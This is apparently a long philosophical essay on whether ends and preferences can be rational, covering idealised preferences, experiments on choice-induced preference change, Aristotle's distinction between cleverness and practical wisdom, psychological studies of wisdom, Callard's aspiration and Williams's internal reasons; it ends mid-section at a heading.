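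Having literally full information would require a mind far larger than any human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and admits he can't explain the appeal to anyone with an ordinary brain. Carlsmith himself would prefer a world of happy puppies. If the galaxy-brained version has authority over him, choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. If not, the process of improvement went too far at some point, and we need a way to tell where.

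A more everyday case is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the book and insight afterwards. A realist can say that which description is correct depends on whether other people's good is worth caring about. Someone who thinks that idealised preferences *determine* what is worth wanting can't say this, because he must first decide whether the altruist's ideal self has read the book.

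Facts alone don't settle whether Rosa should reflect in a calm mood or a passionate one, or in what order she should have her experiences, though either might affect what she ends up wanting. One could let her present wishes decide, and say that her ideal self is the person she now wants to become. But she may be torn or mistaken about who that is. It also isn't obvious why a wish about her own wishes, such as wishing she didn't long to build houses, should overrule the others, since it is just one more thing she wants.

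Letting the ideal self choose the method of idealization doesn't help either, because people tend to approve of whatever process gave them their current values. A thoroughly brainwashed man is grateful to the people who brainwashed him, and the altruist would recommend the novel once she had read it.

Carlsmith allows that the different methods may largely agree, and that partial agreement might be enough. Hardly any plausible ideal version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. The same goes for Viktor, since it is hard to think of a sensible way of improving him that would leave him wanting four hundred tins. Rosa's case is harder because an ideal Rosa who met the architects first may want to build houses, while one who first spent a good year in the shop may not. If so, no fact about her idealised preferences determines which life is better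 for her.

In such cases, Carlsmith thinks, a person can consult her possible selves as advisers, but she has to decide which of them to listen to, and in deciding she partly creates her values. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. Choosing an adviser is then openly a judgment about ends. This avoids the difficulty, but it gives critics little basis for calling people irrational. If Rosa may disown any version of herself whose advice she dislikes, she isn't irrational just for departing from what one of them would want.

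### Whether choosing changes liking

Preferences could be even harder to identify if people's choices alter them. The fox changes his mind about something he can't have. Psychologists have studied a milder case, in which people give up one thing by choosing another.

Jack Brehm reported the original experiment in *Postdecision Changes in Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). He showed each participant eight articles worth between about $15 and $30, among them a toaster, a desk lamp, a stopwatch and a portable radio. Participants rated how desirable each one was, chose between two of them, and then rated them again. On average, they rated the chosen article higher the second time and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this spreading. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes and actions conflict. Someone who has given up a good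 lamp for a toaster feels better if she decides that the lamp wasn't so good.

Researchers repeated the finding for half a century before Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out a flaw in the design. Their simplest illustration, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, comes from a later study of children and monkeys. A child rates three stickers equally, chooses A over B, and then chooses between B and C. The study's researchers expected her to pick B half the time if her first choice hadn't changed how much she liked it. But the ratings are rough, and she probably likes some of the stickers slightly more than others. Of the six possible orders of preference, only three put A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB), and two of those also put C above B. So even if her preferences never change, she should pick B only about a third of the time. The children picked it 37% of the time, which the researchers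 had taken as evidence that rejecting a sticker made them like it less.

Brehm's design has the same weakness. Suppose a woman gives the toaster and the lamp the same rating but has always liked the toaster a little more. She will probably choose the toaster, and she will probably rate it higher than the lamp the second time. Her choice reveals a preference that the first ratings missed, but it need not have changed what she prefers.

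To test this, Chen and Risen asked people to rank fifteen art prints twice and to choose between the two they had placed seventh and ninth in the first ranking. Some participants chose between the two rankings, as in the usual design. Others chose after both rankings, so their choice could not affect either. The table gives the average spreading, which is the number of places the chosen print rose plus the number the rejected print fell.

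| Experiment | Participants | Spreading when they chose between the rankings | Spreading when they chose after both rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second | 100 | 1.94 | 0.94 |

The right-hand column is the important one, because a choice can't cause a change that happened before it. In the first experiment, the two groups didn't differ significantly. In the second, where participants knew they would receive the print they chose, the difference was larger but fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

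Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that, under mild assumptions, the standard design always produces spreading in people whose preferences stay fixed. Alós-Ferrer and Shi disproved this in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* with a counterexample that meets the assumptions but in which fixed preferences can produce negative spreading. They showed that the result does hold when the two options start with identical ratings. They agree that researchers should abandon the design, but they think decades of consistently positive results still have some value as evidence.

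Studies with better designs suggest that a real effect remains. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, first simulated participants with fixed preferences and got the familiar pattern of spreading. They then combined the four results that had dealt properly with this problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (d = 0.26), compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of conventional studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, analysed 43 studies with corrected designs and 2,191 participants. They found an effect of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49 and no evidence that publication bias explained it. If two groups differ by this much and their scores follow a normal curve, a random member of the higher group will outscore a random member of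 the other about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. A large pre-registered online experiment in *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) found no sign of it in decisions under risk. But the average across the 43 studies is hard to dismiss, so even if Ash enjoys her usual flavour a lot now, Bryce can't safely infer that she liked it best when she first picked it.

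Whether these changes are irrational depends on whether a belief changes or only a liking. In one study that Izuma and Murayama describe, participants thought they were choosing between holiday destinations whose names flashed up too quickly to read, but the screen had shown only strings of nonsense letters. Participants still came to like the destinations they believed they had picked, though the statistical evidence was weak, and they didn't do so when a computer made the choice. They can't have learned anything about the destinations by choosing, so they had no new reason to prefer them. If one of them now believes that her destination has better beaches, she is mistaken about a fact. If she just likes the idea of going there a bit more, her liking has a cause but no reason behind it, like Ash's queasiness about pistachio, and it doesn't contradict her beliefs or frustrate her other ends.

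We can learn little about Jayamma from the experiments, because the participants chose freely between similar, mostly small goods, and nobody had deprived them of anything. The results do add to Carlsmith's worry about idealised preferences. People who reflect on their lives make choices along the way, such as which career to try first or which friend to listen to, and each choice may slightly strengthen their preference for whatever they picked. Two equally careful versions of Rosa could end up with different preferences this way without either making a mistake. Because the average effect is so small, it should matter mainly when her options were close to begin with, and it won't give Viktor a reason to keep his tins.

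## Aristotle's clever man and the difference between cleverness and wisdom

A person can be excellent at getting what she wants without being any good at deciding what to want. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls the first ability cleverness and defines it as the power to do whatever leads to the target we have set ourselves, and to hit it. Cleverness deserves praise if the target is noble but is "mere smartness" if the target is bad, even though the ability is the same.

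Suppose Conrad raises money for a living. He can tell within minutes which guest at a dinner will give, and what she needs to hear first. Last year he used this skill to raise money for a children's ward, and this year he is using it just as well to sell shares in a mine that doesn't exist.

Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, since someone who longs to build a hospital ward but can't raise the money won't build one. It also requires being good, which cleverness does not. Aristotle says that a bad man who calculates well gets what he set out to get, so in one sense he has deliberated correctly, but he has got himself "a great evil". Conrad deliberates well about how to sell shares, but not about how to live well.

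Practical wisdom is also broader than expertise. A doctor deliberates about health, but a practically wise person, such as Aristotle's example of the statesman Pericles, deliberates about the good life in general. Aristotle denies practical wisdom to the philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras, who knew remarkable and difficult things but not what was good for themselves. He also thinks practical wisdom takes years to acquire, because it deals with particular situations. Young people can be excellent mathematicians, but he says nobody expects them to have practical wisdom.

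Aristotle argues that practical wisdom isn't a skill, because mistakes made on purpose count against wisdom but not against skill. A piano teacher who plays a wrong note on purpose, to show a pupil how it sounds, is a better pianist than one who plays it by accident. But a man who knowingly treats his brother badly isn't wiser than one who does so by mistake.

Aristotle says that pleasure and pain can also spoil a person's judgment about what to do, but not her judgment about the angles of a triangle. *Notes on Rationality*, an essay on LessWrong, reports a similar contrast made by the philosopher Agnes Callard. A juror with no stake in a trial needs only skill to follow the evidence. The defendant's mother may have the same skill, but she also needs a virtue, because following the evidence could force her to admit that her child is guilty.

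### Who sets the target

Aristotle says that virtue makes a person's goal right and practical wisdom makes her means right, so he doesn't distinguish cleverness from wisdom by making one the skill with means and the other the skill with ends. He also says that we deliberate about what leads to our ends, not about the ends themselves, as a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, he adds that there is no reasoning about the goal, which we have to assume as geometers assume their starting points.

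Aristotle uses "virtue" to mean good character, which people acquire mostly by practice. A child whose parents make her share her toys may eventually share because she enjoys it. If character sets the goal and wisdom only finds the way to it, Aristotle's view resembles Hume's, except that Aristotle thinks some goals are correct.

Jessica Moss defends a reading of this kind in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011). On her view, people first experience things as good by finding them pleasant, and training changes what they find pleasant. Character supplies the end, and reason then puts it into words and works out how to achieve it. For example, sharing comes to seem worthwhile to a generous child through training rather than inference, and she may later learn to say why it is.

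Most scholars have read Aristotle as holding that reason helps to set the end. Hämäläinen, in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, defends this reading against Moss, arguing that we need reason to discern which ends would be good. It has some support in Book VI, where Aristotle describes practical wisdom as the "true apprehension" of the end. But Bermúdez, in *Can reason establish the goals of action?*, points out that the Greek is ambiguous and could mean only that wisdom apprehends what is useful for reaching the end.

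Defenders of reason's role also argue that character gives us only vague ends, such as doing well or acting nobly. If so, we have to use reason to determine what would count as doing well in a particular situation. A woman who wants to be a good daughter has to work out whether that means moving in with her father or finding him a nurse, and in doing so she arguably decides what her end is. We can also use reason to compare ends and drop one that doesn't fit with the others.

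Bermúdez replies that many of Aristotle's examples of ends, such as health, wealth and pleasure, are much less vague than "doing well". Also, if reason could provide a better idea of the good, we might expect Aristotle's ethical works to describe wicked people who reason their way to one, but the works don't. Aristotle thinks arguments about how to live help only people who have been well brought up.

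This evidence is strong, but Moss's reading has difficulties. Bermúdez objects that Aristotle also expects the rational part of the soul to govern the non-rational part, which is hard if the rational part takes all its ends from the non-rational part. He therefore looks for a middle position, which he calls indirect intellectualism. It would also be odd for Aristotle to argue at such length about the goal of human life if argument had no bearing on that goal.

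Moss allows that contemplation, the exercise of theoretical understanding, complicates her view. Aristotle ranks the life of contemplation above every other, but habit alone can't reveal that it is good. Parents can get a child to share before she sees the point of sharing, but nobody can get her to contemplate before she understands anything. If she recites a proof that means nothing to her, she gets none of the pleasure of following it. Moss therefore accepts that the intellect contributes to the end in this case, though she says it does so by building on what character has already made attractive.

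*Reason in Action in Aristotle* questions whether the sentence about marks and means gives virtue and practical wisdom such separate roles. Aristotle may be stating what each mainly contributes, without implying that either works alone. A few lines later, he says in the same style that virtue makes our choice right. But he also says that no choice is right without practical wisdom, so he can't mean that virtue makes it right alone.

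The paper also examines the sentence's role in its chapter, which begins with a puzzle about why anyone needs practical wisdom. Good people already act well, and other people could ask someone wise what to do, as patients ask a doctor without studying medicine. If practical wisdom were only skill in finding the means to good ends, the puzzle would remain, because a wise friend could find the means for you.

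The paper's solution is that good action must express the agent's own knowledge. It compares a Spanish speaker in a bar with someone at the next table who imitates her perfectly. They make the same sounds, but only the first is speaking Spanish. A patient may take a pill because her doctor says it will cure her, while a doctor takes the same pill because she knows what it does. Like the doctor, the wise person acts from her own knowledge, in her case of what is fine about what she is doing.

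People also need practical wisdom after they make a decision. In the paper's example, a woman decides to offer money to her proud brother, who has lost his job. She still has to choose her words, notice how he takes them, and perhaps invite him to lunch before she raises the subject. The paper argues that Aristotle brings in cleverness here because carrying out a decision well takes more than making it. This weakens the case for reading Aristotle as a Humean, since it gives reason a much larger role than finding means. But it doesn't show that the sister arrived at her end, helping her brother, through reason.

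On all of these readings, a person needs good ends to be practically wise. The readings differ on whether she has those ends because she is wise or because of her upbringing. If Moss is right, the competence about ends attributed to wisdom belongs largely to trained feeling. That needn't make it less reliable, since a piano tuner can hear that a piano is out of tune before she can explain how. But she can also check her ear against an electronic meter, and there is no such instrument for checking feelings about ends.

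Aristotle seems to offer nothing like the meter. He says that only a good person can see the right end, because wickedness distorts our view of what to aim at. He also says that full virtue and practical wisdom require each other. Someone growing up can develop the two together. Aristotle compares a kind child without judgment to a strong body without sight, and she becomes fully virtuous as she gains judgment. But this mutual dependence is more of a problem for somebody trying to find out who is wise. If Conrad says that only people like him can see what is worth having, Aristotle can call him corrupt, but Conrad can say the same of Aristotle.

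### What modern philosophers think a wise person has

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Socrates perhaps the paradigm of a wise person in Western culture. In Plato's *Apology*, the oracle at Delphi says that nobody is wiser than Socrates. Puzzled, Socrates looks for someone wiser. The craftsmen he questions know their crafts, but they wrongly think this makes them wise about the most important matters too. Socrates concludes that he is wiser only in that he doesn't think he knows what he doesn't know.

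Some philosophers take this to mean that wisdom is humility about one's knowledge. Sharon Ryan's older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this approach from four others, which identify wisdom with accuracy about what one knows, with knowledge, with a mixture of these, and with rationality. Humility would have protected the craftsmen from a mistake about ends, but it wouldn't have given them better ends.

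Robert Nozick and Stephen Grimm both count the means to a good life among the things a wise person knows. EncycloReader, a collection of reference articles, quotes Nozick defining wisdom as an understanding of what is important that informs how a person thinks or acts. A mechanic who is wise about engines may be a careless father and so lack wisdom in this general sense.

Nozick's wise person also knows what people give up by using those means, which suggests that skill with means and wisdom about ends are hard to separate. Conrad could double his income by working every evening, but he would lose the time he spends with his daughter. To decide whether that is too much to lose, he has to know how much that time matters. So a person can't judge whether a means is worth the sacrifice without judging ends, although a Humean will say that this judgment is only about how much *Conrad* cares about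 them.

Philippa Foot, in the title essay of *Virtues and Vices* (1978), divides wisdom in much the same way. A wise person knows the means to certain good ends and knows how much particular ends are worth. Foot contrasts this with cleverness, which can serve any end. She thinks any ordinary adult can acquire the knowledge that wisdom requires, but a wise person must also want the good things she knows how to do, such as looking after her children. Foot therefore agrees with Aristotle that a swindler can't be wise.

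Dennis Whitcomb disagrees. In his view, wisdom combines knowledge of how to live well with a deep understanding of the world, and a person can have both without living well. He gives the example of Mephistopheles, the devil to whom Faust sells his soul. Mephistopheles knows what advice will ruin Faust's life, so he presumably also knows what advice would make it go well. Whitcomb thinks he is wicked but still wise. He also thinks a wise person who becomes depressed and stops acting on what she knows is still wise.

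The depressed person is Whitcomb's better example. If she still gives her friends excellent advice about their lives, it seems harsh to say that she has lost her wisdom. Mephistopheles is a more doubtful example, because he can recognise what other people ought to want, but this knowledge plays no part in what he wants. Whether we call him wise depends on whether wisdom means *knowing* which ends are good or also *having* them. Nicholas Maxwell, whom EncycloReader also quotes, settles this by including the desire to realise what is of value in his definition of wisdom.

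On Ryan's own theory, a wise person has many justified beliefs, including beliefs about how to live rationally, has few unjustified ones, and is deeply committed to living rationally. The theory does not explicitly require good ends or knowledge of them. Ryan requires justified belief rather than knowledge because an ancient sage could have been wise and still wrong about much of the natural world.

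How ends enter Ryan's account of wisdom depends on what "rationally" means. If practical rationality is only skill with means, her wise person could efficiently pursue almost any end. Ryan rules out the worst cases by including moral rationality, but a Humean will then ask what makes an end morally irrational. In their reply, Fileva and Tresan object that her use of "rationality" needs more explanation, and that she doesn't say whether the kinds she mentions are the only ones. They also doubt that anyone can give a definition of wisdom that is informative but not circular.

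Valerie Tiberius comes closest to treating wisdom as a skill about ends that doesn't depend on realism. Her wise person can shift her attention when circumstances change, keep her troubles in perspective, and recognise what she is like. These habits help her choose ends and live by them, but the standard of success is what she herself could endorse on reflection.

### What the wise neighbour knows

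Suppose Conrad has given up the mine and returned to honest work. A firm offers him twice his salary to spend four years abroad. His twelve-year-old daughter would stay behind with her mother. He has already looked into the tax, the flights and the school holidays. He asks his neighbour Ines, a retired midwife whom everyone on the street considers wise, and she tells him not to go.

Ines knows nothing about the firm that Conrad hasn't told her. If her wisdom is about ends, there should be something else she knows that he doesn't.

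A realist can say that Ines knows a truth about value, namely that four years of a child's life are worth more than the money. This explains how Conrad could be making a mistake even if he went and never regretted it, and why people admire wisdom more than good taste in furniture. But the realist has to explain how Ines found this out, and Sharon Street's argument makes it hard to assume that evolution gave her reliable feelings about children. Ines would also get no sign that she had overrated parenthood as definite as the one a midwife gets within hours of misjudging a birth.

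Aristotle would look for the answer in human nature. If there is such a thing as a flourishing human life, Ines may have seen more of it than Conrad has. *Notes on Rationality* quotes the writer Will Wilkinson's objection that there is no sensible natural fact about what fulfilling one's potential would be. The essay answers that people confidently call blindness and paralysis disabilities, so they must have some idea of flourishing, and that they can judge courage or patience similarly.

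This answer works better for blindness than for Conrad's decision. Sight helps with nearly everything anyone might want to do, so a Humean can agree too that losing it is usually bad. But Conrad has to choose between two things that belong to many good lives, and the idea of flourishing doesn't determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The realist must also account for Mephistopheles, who could know everything Ines knows and use it to persuade Conrad to go.

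Alternatively, Ines's knowledge may be about Conrad. She has noticed that he rings his daughter twice a night when he travels, and that he spent his last well-paid job wishing it were over. She suspects that he wants the salary mainly to impress a father who died years ago. She has also watched many families and knows what people tend to regret. On this view, she is wise because she understands his deeper concerns, and how they fit together, better than he does.

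This view doesn't require truths about value independent of what anyone cares about, so a Humean can accept it. On this view, wisdom is also easier to learn, because Conrad's later life gives Ines some evidence of whether she was right. The evidence is imperfect, since people grow attached to whatever they chose, but it explains why someone with a lot of life experience might give better advice than someone cleverer.

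A problem with this view is that the ideally coherent Caligula could have a wise adviser too. The adviser might notice that Caligula is bored by the arena and that he enjoys watching people lose hope. She would show the same insight into his concerns as Ines shows into Conrad's. Some people will say that she is perceptive but not wise, and if they are right, understanding a person's concerns isn't enough for wisdom. Also, when someone's concerns could fit together in two equally good ways, as Rosa's might, there is no single right answer for an adviser to know.

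A sceptic can say that Ines knows nothing about ends. On this view, people call her wise because they also rank children above salaries, and ambitious bankers might call her timid. This explains why a cult's followers call its leader wise and nobody else does, and it doesn't require any special knowledge of ends or special facts about them.

But if we used "wise" only to praise ends we share, Conrad would have little reason to ask Ines what he should care about. He would have to know what he cared about before he could tell whether she was wise, and then he wouldn't need her advice. People also sometimes call a person wise whose ends they reject. An atheist may think an abbess is the wisest woman she has met, although the atheist herself wouldn't give a week of her life to prayer.

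The sceptic can answer that this praise is for qualities other than good ends, such as patience or long experience. The essayist and programmer Graham (2007) takes a similar view in *Is It Worth Being Wise?*. He thinks that people who look for a single thing called wisdom have been misled by grammar. A wise person, he says, usually knows the right thing to do, and various qualities help her to know it, including self-discipline and empathy. He also distinguishes wise people, who do well on average across all situations, from smart people, who do spectacularly well in a few.

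Some invented scores out of 10 show what he means.

| Situation | Conrad | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money | 10 | 6 |
| Negotiating a contract | 9 | 7 |
| Quarrelling with a relative | 3 | 7 |
| Coping with illness in the family | 2 | 8 |
| Advising a friend | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 5.6 | 7 |
| Best | 10 | 8 |

Conrad's best score is higher, so he is smarter, but Ines is wiser because she has the higher average. Graham adds that intelligence and wisdom differ more as people face more kinds of situations. If people only raised money, a person's best score would also be her average.

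This account fits much of ordinary usage, but it leaves open what the scores measure. If they measure how well people achieve their own aims, an efficient Caligula could average 9 and count as wiser than Ines. If they measure how good the results are, whoever assigns them has to judge ends. So Graham may be right that wisdom isn't a single quality, but this doesn't rule out that it involves judging what is worth wanting.

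The sceptic's answer also becomes less sceptical once it includes these qualities. Patience, experience and empathy are useful to Ines partly because they help her notice what Conrad would be sorry to lose. If so, she knows something about ends, though only about his. The sceptic and the Humean both deny that she could still be right if Conrad went abroad, understood himself perfectly, and remained glad that he had gone.

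### How psychologists measure wisdom

Psychologists have tried to measure wisdom without first settling what makes an end good. The best-known method comes from Paul Baltes and Ursula Staudinger in Berlin. They gave people a difficult situation to think about aloud, such as a fifteen-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained judges then scored the answers on five criteria:

- knowledge of facts about life;
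- knowledge of how to deal with its problems;
- attention to the circumstances and stage of life of the people involved;
- recognition that people have different values;
- recognition and management of uncertainty.

On the Berlin researchers' test of wisdom, someone who says that marriage at fifteen is simply wrong gets a low score. A high scorer might agree that it is usually a bad idea, but ask whether the girl is dying, or lives in a society where such marriages are normal. The researchers' definition of wisdom does mention ends, since it describes wisdom as knowledge used for the good of oneself and others. But their criteria mostly reward seeing a problem from many sides. The criterion about values gives credit for recognising that other people have different values, and doesn't assess whose are better.

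In a 1996 study, Staudinger and Baltes also found that people gave wiser answers after imagining what someone whose advice they valued would say. This helped as much as actually consulting such a person, which suggests that people have some wisdom they don't ordinarily use. The finding also suggests that Conrad could have got part of the benefit of asking Ines by picturing her reply, although he would need to have known her for a while.

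Scores on the tests generally don't show the relationship between wisdom and age that Aristotle claimed. Perhaps years alone don't bring the right experience, or perhaps the tests measure quick and fluent thinking about strangers' problems, which isn't what people value in older relatives.

In 2019 a group of wisdom researchers met in Toronto to look for common ground. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020), by Igor Grossmann, whose team studied the words "rational" and "reasonable", and colleagues, presents the resulting model. It defines wisdom as morally grounded excellence in social-cognitive processing, which roughly means thinking well about people and their problems with good aims. The first part of the model is a set of habits of thought, including considering several perspectives, balancing them, adapting to the context, and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. The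 second is moral grounding, which covers aims such as balancing one's own interests with other people's and pursuing the truth.

The first part is neutral about ends in much the way that cleverness is. A swindler has to see things from his victims' point of view, adapt to each of them, and know what he doesn't know about their finances. Under the model, he isn't wise because he lacks moral grounding. But the researchers built moral grounding into their definition rather than discovering it by testing people's ability to choose ends. Someone who thinks concern for other people is just one taste among others will say the model describes people whom psychologists admire.

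In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (2024), Maksim Rudnev, Grossmann and colleagues asked participants in 16 groups to rate several kinds of people, such as doctors, teachers and politicians, on 19 characteristics, and then to judge how wise each was. Participants also rated themselves. The researchers used convenience samples, recruiting whoever was easy to reach, so the groups don't represent whole countries.

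Two dimensions accounted for most of the pattern in every region. The researchers call one reflective orientation, which includes thinking logically, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. They call the other socio-emotional awareness, which includes caring for others and listening to them. Participants rated people who were high on both as the wisest. They rated unreflective but moderately caring people as the least wise, which suggests that kindness does little to make an unreflective person seem wise. Participants considered themselves less reflective than most of the wise figures, but more socially aware.

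Caring for others is partly a matter of ends, so most people evidently don't think of wisdom as skill with means alone. But neither dimension is about working out which ends to have. Someone could score highly on both by being thoughtful and kind while pursuing aims she had never examined. Agreement across twelve countries also cannot show that caring about others is worth more than money. People everywhere may have noticed a truth, or they may agree only because they all benefit from having caring neighbours.

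A test of skill about ends would have to compare how well people choose what to pursue, and someone would have to judge their choices. The least controversial judges would be the participants themselves, each looking back on her own choices some years later. That would test whether wise advisers can predict what people will stand by, and Ines might do very well. A realist would object that participants could be contented and still be wrong, which no follow-up questionnaire could rule out.

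## The music student and reasoning about ends

Ines can advise Conrad partly because he already cares about his daughter. Other people try to care about something that doesn't yet matter to them. Agnes Callard's best-known example is a student who takes a music appreciation class to learn to value classical music, which she doesn't much enjoy. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls her Jane. To get through the assigned symphonies, Jane promises herself chocolate, or daydreams about walking into a concert hall as someone who loves music. Her classmate Brad wants a good grade and doesn't care whether he learns to appreciate anything. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse any shortcut that left her as indifferent to music as before.

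### Why Jane enrols

Jane has trouble saying why she is in the class. She sounds like Brad if she mentions an end she already has, such as the grade, but if she mentions the value of music, she claims an appreciation she doesn't have. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, describes a similar beginner, Bill, who listens to one piece every night before bed and buys a symphony subscription, although this takes time and money from projects he already cares about. Saying he does it for the intrinsic value of music would sound hollow, because he doesn't yet appreciate that value.

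Jane's future ends don't seem to justify enrolling either. In three years she may love Schubert and be glad she took the class, but she doesn't love Schubert now and may never. Her later approval wouldn't be enough anyway, since Carlsmith's brainwashed man also approves of his new values.

Callard contrasts Jane's kind of change, which she calls aspiration, with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to suit values they already have. Callard kept refusing the meat that her relatives in Hungary had cooked, so she gave up vegetarianism to be a good guest. She already valued hospitality, so she knew what she would gain. But when she began a doctorate in classics, she could only have said that she hoped for a fulfilling life, because she had yet to discover what was good about the work.

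Callard answers that Jane acts on a *proleptic* reason, one that anticipates a better reason she doesn't have yet. One side of this reason, which includes the grade, appeals to Jane as she is now. The other side is the value of music, which she will fully appreciate only if she succeeds. According to Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), someone with a proleptic reason knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. So Jane can honestly say that she is there for the music, provided she admits that she can't yet explain what is good about it.

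Katsafanas doubts that this requires a new kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his head and meeting a challenge. He kept running until he loved the running itself. At every stage he had enough ordinary reasons to go out, and over time he acquired more. He also thinks ordinary reasons often modify each other, as when an athlete wants to win but only against opponents who might beat him. People seldom understand their goals completely. Jane can say that music seems worthwhile to her, or that people she respects get a lot out of it, and this is enough to make sense of what she is doing.

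Katsafanas seems right that Jane has ordinary reasons to enrol, but those reasons don't explain how she will judge the result. Suppose that after a year she has made friends in the class and enjoys the walk there, but still hears nothing much in a string quartet. The class has served several of her ends, yet she will think she has failed at what she set out to do. A Humean can explain this too, because when she enrols Jane already wants to hear what other people hear in quartets, even though this end is vague and she can't describe what would satisfy it.

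Distinguishing Jane's class from a bad one is harder. A course might teach people to value radios being on, and after a year its graduates might cross town with ladders to turn radios on and say they used to be blind to the value of it. Callard sets such cases aside by assuming that the changes she discusses are for the better. A realist can say that music is worth appreciating and switched-on radios aren't. A Humean can point out that Jane learns to notice things that are really there, such as a theme that returns in another key, and comes to enjoy them. Radio students who notice nothing new and enjoy nothing are like Quinn's man with his ladder. But if they come to enjoy having radios on, they are like the man who counts grass, and a Humean has no further objection.

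### The adviser who kept drinking bad coffee

Cognitive Wonderland's *Bad Coffee and the Meaning of Rationality* describes the essayist's academic adviser, who made the opposite choice. He always drank the coffee from the department's kitchenettes, and when a student tried to interest him in good coffee, he said he actively didn't want to develop a better palate. The student thought this was irrational, since the adviser would get more out of coffee if he learned what tasted good. The adviser answered that people can have preferences about their own preferences, and that he preferred to remain someone who didn't know what good coffee was.

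The essay suggests that the student and the adviser may have had different views of what learning about coffee involves. In the student's view, the adviser already has an undiscovered taste for good coffee. He is like someone who eats food he hates in a free cafeteria every day because he won't try the other dishes, which does seem foolish. In the adviser's view, he would be *acquiring* a taste, and he may have good reasons not to want it. He might dislike coffee snobs. He might also expect to drink mostly kitchenette coffee for the rest of his career and to enjoy it less once he knows what is wrong with it.

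Some invented numbers show when this last worry is justified. Suppose he now gets 5 units of enjoyment from a cup of kitchenette coffee. If he trained his palate, he would get 8 from a good cup and only 3 from a kitchenette cup. If one cup in ten were good, his average would be

0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5,

so he is better off as he is. If half his cups were good, the average would be 5.5 and he would gain by learning. The two choices come out equal when 40% of his cups are good.

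The adviser can be mistaken about the facts. He may not have noticed that an excellent café has opened beside his office, or he may overestimate how much the old coffee would come to bother him. Jane can make the same kinds of mistake, for example if her hearing for pitch is so poor that she will never follow a fugue. If both of them have the facts right, a Humean has no grounds to criticize either, and needn't say that Jane should teach the adviser to be more like her. A realist could hold that he is missing something worth having, but with coffee the loss is small and he might reasonably accept it.

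### What deliberation can reach

In *Internal and External Reasons*, Williams proposed a limit on what anyone can have reason to do. He describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. If the man mixes it with tonic and drinks it, he acts rationally given what he believes, but it would be very odd to say that he has a reason to drink it; he only thinks he does. People can also have reasons they don't know about, when learning some fact would move them to act.

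Williams uses S for everything that motivates a person, including her desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotion and dispositions to judge things good or bad. On his view, she has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from S, without relying on false beliefs. He calls such reasons internal.

For Williams, deliberation can involve more than finding means. Someone can work out how to fit several ends into a day, or decide which of two conflicting ends matters more to her. She may also imagine an outcome more concretely and find that she no longer wants it, or that she wants something new. So deliberation can add to or subtract from her set of motivations, which Williams calls S.

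Deliberation has to start from a person's existing motives. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family tell him that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and none of his motives would lead him to enlist. His family may insist that he has a reason to enlist anyway, and Williams asks what they could mean. They might mean that Owen would want to enlist if he deliberated correctly, whatever he cared about beforehand. They would then need to explain how he could reason his way there from motives that don't support it. A moving speech might change his mind, but that wouldn't show that he had deliberated correctly.

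Williams concludes that such claims about "external" reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. Critics can still call a person cruel, selfish or imprudent. But if they call him irrational while admitting that nothing he cares about supports their demand, Williams thinks they are bluffing.

A realist will reply that Owen could fail to see a real value, and that this would be a failure of reason even if no argument from his present motives could correct it. Williams challenges the realist to say what correct deliberation would look like in such a case, but he doesn't prove that there is no answer. He also admits that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. If a long conversation with his grandfather left Owen eager to enlist, people could disagree about whether he had reasoned his way to this or been won over. The limit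 of deliberation is therefore vague, but a Humean can accept this because all of a person's reasons still trace back to what she cares about.

### Making a vague end definite

Many ends are too vague to act on. Suppose Pilar wants to do something useful for her town. She could stand for the council, mend footpaths or teach children to swim. If she chooses swimming lessons, giving them is the useful thing she does. The lessons don't cause it in the way a bus ride causes her to arrive in town. Williams credits Aurel Kolnai with the point that merely discovering what causes what isn't yet practical reasoning. He also refers readers to David Wiggins, who held that the hard part of deliberation is often seeing what would count as a good way of realising an end.

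Pilar can choose non-arbitrarily even though mended footpaths are useful too. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Henry Richardson proposes specifying an end so that it fits best with all one's other ends. Trained perception helps a person notice which of her ends a situation affects. Pilar hates meetings, keeps her evenings for her husband and misses the company of children, so Saturday swimming lessons suit her better than the council. Richardson (1994) later developed a theory on which people can determine their final goals rationally.

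This method stays within Williams's limit, because Pilar begins with a vague end and adjusts it to the rest of what she wants. She can also make mistakes that aren't about means. If she joined the council because it sounded more important, and then sat through three years of meetings, she would have misjudged what her end consisted of. But there isn't always a single best fit, since mending footpaths with her husband might have suited her equally well. The ideally coherent Caligula could also use this method, with the same care, to specify the end of making people suffer.

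### Choosing an end because one needs an end

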